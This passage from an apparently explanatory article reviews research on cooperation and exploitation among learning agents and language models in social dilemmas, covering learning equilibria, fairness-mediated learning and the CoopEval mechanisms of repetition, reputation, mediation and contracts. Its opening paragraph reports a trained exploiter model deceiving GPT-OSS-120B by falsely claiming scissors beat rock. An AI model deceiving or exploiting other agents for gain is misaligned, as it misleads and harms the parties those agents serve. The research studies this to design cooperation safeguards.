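In the harder test, researchers trained a new agent specifically to profit from a fixed opponent. A small Qwen model learned to exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the exploiter began to outscore its opponent in Trust-and-Split, sometimes by telling it that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed less. Exploiters trained against aligned agents learned to cooperate because they could find no strategy that scored higher.

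This is the best evidence so far that trained language models can withstand a trained exploiter, but the test was narrow. All the games had two players, the aligned agents no longer learned while the exploiter trained against them, and the exploiter was an ordinary learner, not one trained to extort. Two of the eight aligned runs still ended in greed. With the same settings, all three runs of another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, broke down and produced malformed text.

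The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, instructing untrained models to reciprocate. These models did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperated less reliably than aligned agents in the other two games.

### When owners choose the algorithm

The owner of an exploiter that learns chooses its learning algorithm. Clifton and Riché's 2020 working draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore separates a base game, in which agents choose actions, from a learning game, in which their owners choose learning algorithms. Each owner's payoff in the learning game is the long-run average reward that its agent earns. A set of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if no owner can gain by replacing only its own.

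Agents can be in equilibrium in the base game when their owners are not. Suppose two owners each choose between an agent that follows its own reward and the extortioner from the earlier example, and that two reward-followers have learned to cooperate. The owners' payoffs per round are then:

| | Other sends reward-follower | Other sends extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| **Sends reward-follower** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 |
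| **Sends extortioner** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Mutual cooperation between reward-followers is not a learning equilibrium, because either owner can raise its payoff from 2 to 2.5 by sending an extortioner instead. If these are the only two algorithms available and owners don't randomize between them, every learning equilibrium has one extortioner and one reward-follower. Each owner would prefer to be the one sending the extortioner, but if both send one, both get nothing.

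Owners may do better with an algorithm that doesn't simply pursue their own payoff. McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with fairness-mediated team learning. A selfish learner tries small random changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its payoff. A fairness-mediated learner mostly keeps changes that raise the two agents' total payoff when they are earning about the same, and changes that narrow the gap between their payoffs when they aren't.

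In a repeated donation game where a donor gives up 1 so that its partner gains 2 (c = 1, b = 2), two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs. A pair with one selfish learner and one fairness-minded learner usually reached it. Starting from mutual defection, the fairness-minded learner cooperates occasionally because that raises the pair's total payoff. Its concern for fairness then keeps it from giving unconditionally, and once its cooperation depends strongly enough on its partner's, cooperating becomes profitable for the selfish learner too.

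Both parts of the rule are necessary. Learners that optimized only the total payoff ended up giving to selfish partners that defected, and those that optimized only fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs. The rule also benefits its owner only in the long run. Selfish learning did better when agents had fewer than about 20 opportunities to change their strategies, while the fairness-minded rule did better after about 60, whatever the mix of rules in the population. McAvoy and colleagues thus show that a population of selfish learners is unstable in this game. But they compared only a few rules, so one they didn't try might still exploit the fairness-minded rule.

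### Choosing among learning equilibria

Clifton and Riché construct algorithms that form a learning equilibrium. Each agent learns the behaviour that maximises an agreed measure of the welfare of the two agents' owners, and checks whether the other agent is doing the same. If the other deviates, the agent switches for a limited time to behaviour that keeps the other's payoff low, then gives it another chance. They prove that neither owner can gain by sending a different algorithm, provided each agent can verify which algorithm the other is following and several technical conditions hold.

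Agents usually can't verify how another agent learns, so Clifton and Riché also tried a version that infers this from the other agent's actions, using a statistical test of whether they fit those of a cooperative learner. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate. When paired with a naive learner, the agent detected and punished the defection, and both ended up defecting. It avoided exploitation but did not restore production, unlike the aligned language models, whose responses led a naive learner to cooperate.

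The owners must also agree on the measure of welfare. Suppose one arrangement gives them 5 and 1, another gives each 2.5, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. The first arrangement has the higher sum of payoffs, at 6 against 5, but the second has the higher product, known as Nash welfare, at 6.25 against 5. If one owner's agent maximises the sum and the other's maximises the product, each may treat the other's honest attempt to cooperate as a defection and punish it. Clifton and Riché propose that the owners settle on a measure before they deploy their agents. The owners can do this without knowing what environment the agents will face, but they have to cooperate with each other first.

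### Rules that make exploitation unprofitable

A further option is to change the game so that exploitation doesn't pay. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of doing this:

- **Repetition:** the same agents play again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** agents change partners every round and see a record of their new partner's recent actions. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
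- **Mediation:** an agent can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows.
- **Contracts:** agents can agree on payments that depend on what each one does.

Our donation game shows how mediators and contracts work. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Two agents that delegate get 2 each, and an agent that tries to exploit a delegating partner gets 0. Or suppose a contract requires a defector to give 2 to a partner that cooperated. Against a cooperator, an agent then gets 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 0 by defecting and −1 + 2 = 1 by cooperating, so cooperating is always better. In the experiment, the agents proposed mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

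The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Their instructions were to maximise their own points. They played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each gain by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers also simulated owners who gradually switch to whichever models earn more. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the averages were:

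| Rules | All six models equally common | After owners switch |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, so it lost out when owners switched. With repetition, mediation or contracts, switching instead raised cooperation close to its maximum. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism, though only in a weaker sense for the simpler reputation system. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of them.

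Mediation and contracts worked best at first, but they enforce exchange rather than create a high-trust equilibrium. Only repetition both relied on the agents' own responses to one another and kept working when owners switched.

Reputation did badly because the models didn't reward good records. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so an agent gained little by producing. The gossiping agents described earlier did much better with changing partners, perhaps because all the agents in a group used the same model and judged each other in words.

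Contracts helped protect production, but some producers still received much lower payoffs than others. When all six models were equally common, Gemini without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14, more than it would get if every model cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

The owners in this simulation could choose only among six general-purpose models, none trained to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents built to do so to future work. Repetition may be more vulnerable to such agents than its score of 0.99 suggests, since Piche and colleagues' small exploiter learned to profit from a much larger model in a repeated game. Under a contract or a mediator with enforced rules, such an exploiter would have to get the others to accept bad terms before play began.
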